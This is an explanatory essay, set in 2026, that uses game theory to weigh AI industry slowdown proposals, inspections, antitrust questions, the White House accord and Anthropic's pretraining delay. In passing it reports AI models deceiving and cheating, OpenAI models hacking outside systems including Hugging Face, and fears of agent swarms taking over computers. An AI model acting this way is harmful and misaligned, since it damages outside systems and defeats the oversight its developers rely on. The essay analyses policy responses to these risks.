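| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 4 | 0 |
| Go fast, if winning alone looks attractive | 5 | 2 |
| Go fast, if winning alone looks dangerous | 3 | 2 |

If going fast alone is worth 5, each company does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both go fast and get 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't change it, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

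Fear of disaster can turn this into a trust dilemma, in which a company prefers to go slow as long as its rival does. If it thinks that rushing ahead alone could end in a loss of control, it may value that result at only 3. Let p be the probability that the rival goes slow. Going slow is worth 4p on average, and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so going slow is better when

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

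A company that is 60% sure its rival will slow down will therefore go fast, even though it fears a disaster and would prefer both to slow down. If inspectors could raise its confidence to 80%, it would slow down.

Inspections can help even in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone does not. Suppose that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a company that secretly goes fast, early enough for its rival to speed up as well, so that both get 2. Cheating on a rival that goes slow then yields 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6 on average, less than the 4 from keeping the agreement. Inspections also protect the honest company, which gets 1.6 on average instead of 0 when its rival cheats. With these numbers, going slow is the better choice for a company that sees more than about a 22% chance that its rival will go slow too.

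Amodei's plan for slowing down starts with outside evaluators. In his September essay, he proposed that every frontier developer give evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to a limit without telling competitors how its models work.

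The inspectors would still need a limit they could check. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would rather cap the computing power used for AI research, as its researcher Eli Lifland explains in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Inspectors can measure computing power, but they would have to judge whether a model's safety had improved enough, and Lifland thinks disputes about such judgements are unavoidable for now.

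### From a statement to a lawsuit

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not promise to slow down themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is the problem shown in the table above.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge", which in game theory means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Even if most researchers privately want the option of slowing down, each may hesitate if they think they are alone. A public list of names can raise everyone's estimate of p, although it can't show what the signatories' employers will do.

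A later copy of the statement has 1,386 signatories. They include Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist, who warned that the plan would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Critics accused the signatories of seeking favourable regulation, showing off their virtue and being naive about China. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), a newsletter summary of the dispute, found merit in all these complaints. The last complaint is unfair to the employees, most of whom don't decide what their companies do, but it is a reasonable question for the chief executives and chief scientists who signed. Schulman himself wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

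On 12 September, Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others proposed one, because researchers had no good use for the extra time. Using the models of that time to study the dangers of agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

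His competitors answered the same day. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

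Musk, Altman and Hassabis had agreed with the proposal's direction, but not with any particular speed. Only Anthropic committed that day to giving embedded evaluators access. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips throughout the AI industry, so it would lose sales if its customers all bought fewer. China's government did not take up the proposal.

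Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's xAI. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they said would make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the public replies of 12 September and the July statement as evidence. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

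The plaintiffs object to companies replacing competition with a private agreement. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making certain agreements that harm customers. In the table above, though, slowing down alone is the worst result for a company, and slowing down becomes worthwhile when competitors agree to do it too. A strict reading of the law could therefore leave a company free to be careful only when doing so hurts it most.

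The plaintiffs may have trouble proving an agreement, because three executives publicly praised an essay but set no limits and arranged no penalties. The companies would be at greater legal risk if they negotiated the enforceable limits that would make a slowdown work. Customers also have reason to be suspicious, since companies could call an ordinary cartel a safety measure.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Both can be right, because a company can share test methods or invite evaluators without agreeing on how fast to train its models. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because he thought they could use it to stifle competition.

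### Self-policing at the White House

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then check the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

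The accord created no new legal requirements, but it left open the possibility of making the measures law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

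The accord mainly concerns how companies check their models, so a company could follow all four steps and still train its next model as fast as possible. The outside auditors would also have less influence than Amodei's embedded evaluators if they visited only occasionally and saw only what the company showed them.

That same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which gave critics of self-policing a good example. The accord's board committee is supposed to hear about such problems and have them fixed. But its members would still be directors of a company that might lose money if they acted, and the accord sets no fine if they do nothing.

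Self-policing has some advantages. Companies know their own systems best and can change their controls faster than a legislature can change a law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help good practices spread. But regular meetings between competitors worry antitrust lawyers, and a president's approval doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law.

### A six-week delay

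Anthropic went further than the accord in November. It delayed pretraining, the initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

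The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment, security and other safety projects. It had already moved dozens in recent months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic had limited the internal use of one frontier model until it could do more tests, and that its pause on releases would last until its misuse filters improved. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

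Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up half its lead. But Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so when training starts, the company may have better methods than it would have had in November.

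Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least initially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so how much it slows them depends on how much better the new model is.

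Lifland estimated what such waits would do if companies used them after every improvement from January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
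|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the middle two columns) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his figures are very uncertain. But if they are roughly right, both waits are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

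The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to 50. After reading the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that reaching the critical level would take six more generations of Claude. Even if a 14-day wait delayed each generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

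Lifland is more positive and thinks the 14-day wait has some value, partly because it lets Anthropic practise a method it might later need to use for longer. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, while trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

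Amodei rejects a pause. His disagreement with those who support one is partly about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of work could make powerful AI safe, a modest slowdown might be enough. If it would take ten years, the companies could carry out every measure in Amodei's essay and still build powerful AI long before they knew how to make it safe.

The belief that somebody will build AI anyway is also an argument against a long pause. Martin calls this belief a "collective fatalism" in the industry. On this view, the most anyone can do is slow development enough to get safeguards ready in time, which suits companies that want to keep building.

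### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more radical promise than pacing: it would stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and help it instead. OpenAI suggested that the promise might typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A promise by trailing teams to help the leader could protect safety better than an equal slowdown. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, the leader takes risks because a team behind it might overtake it by taking more. If that team has credibly promised to help, the leader can be more careful. The promise also requires less trust between companies, since the leader doesn't have to prove that it is slowing down.

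OpenAI has not stopped competing. According to Basu, by late September 2026 it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Its leaders could argue that the promise did not apply because no competitor was close enough to AGI, careful enough, or clearly ahead of OpenAI. The companies are now so evenly matched that none may be clearly ahead until it is too late to help.

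Keeping the promise would also be far more expensive now than in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit with a small staff. Today its employees and investors own shares whose value depends on its ability to compete, and helping a rival finish first could destroy much of that value. Joining forces with a leading competitor would probably also raise antitrust questions. The charter is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared in 2018 than of what the company would do if Anthropic or Google pulled ahead.

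Pacing requires much less of a company. Each company can keep its staff, products and place in the race, which may be why competitors could endorse it within hours.

### Who gains from slowing down

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some merit, because the costs of regulation can protect established companies. A $20 million audit would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent rate, but a fifth of the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million a year.

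However, some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic more than smaller companies. His proposed waiting period would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly slow the companies that build them. Mowshowitz also quotes him saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that AI companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. A company that only wanted protection from regulators would more likely ask for a weak national law that overrode state laws.

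A slowdown could protect whoever is ahead. If every company moved at half speed, a three-month lead would take six months to close, and the leader would have longer to sell the best model. Companies that are behind might support a pause by the leader because it would give them time to catch up. Support from both leaders and followers therefore doesn't show that all of them put safety first.

Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company did not wait for an agreement. A company that only wanted to keep the companies' current ranking would have insisted that the others slow down first. The delay also partly met Sacks's dare to act without the government.

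Yet the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it may also set Anthropic's research back only slightly. Its customers could still lose patience if the next model arrives weeks late, and moving 100 experts to safety work is a sacrifice regardless of the schedule. But its investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

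One day's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have thought better security would help sell Claude. AI shares had fallen in the days after the September call for an industry-wide slowdown, so investors may worry less about one company delaying one model than about the whole industry buying fewer chips. Either way, the November announcement could have pleased both a founder who cares about safety and one who cares about the share price.

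In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing its competitors. That November, it unilaterally delayed a model, even though its competitors were still only months behind. Fear of competitors can't explain this change unless Anthropic had come to fear them less.

It may have. After 12 September, Anthropic had some reason to think its competitors would slow down too, even though their statements were vague. But the Hugging Face attack and the faster pace of AI research had also made rushing look more dangerous. In the example's terms, either p had risen or the value of going fast alone had fallen. Amodei's essays emphasise the second explanation. Anthropic would give stronger evidence for it by extending the delay in January if its safety work wasn't ready, especially if a competitor had just released a better model.
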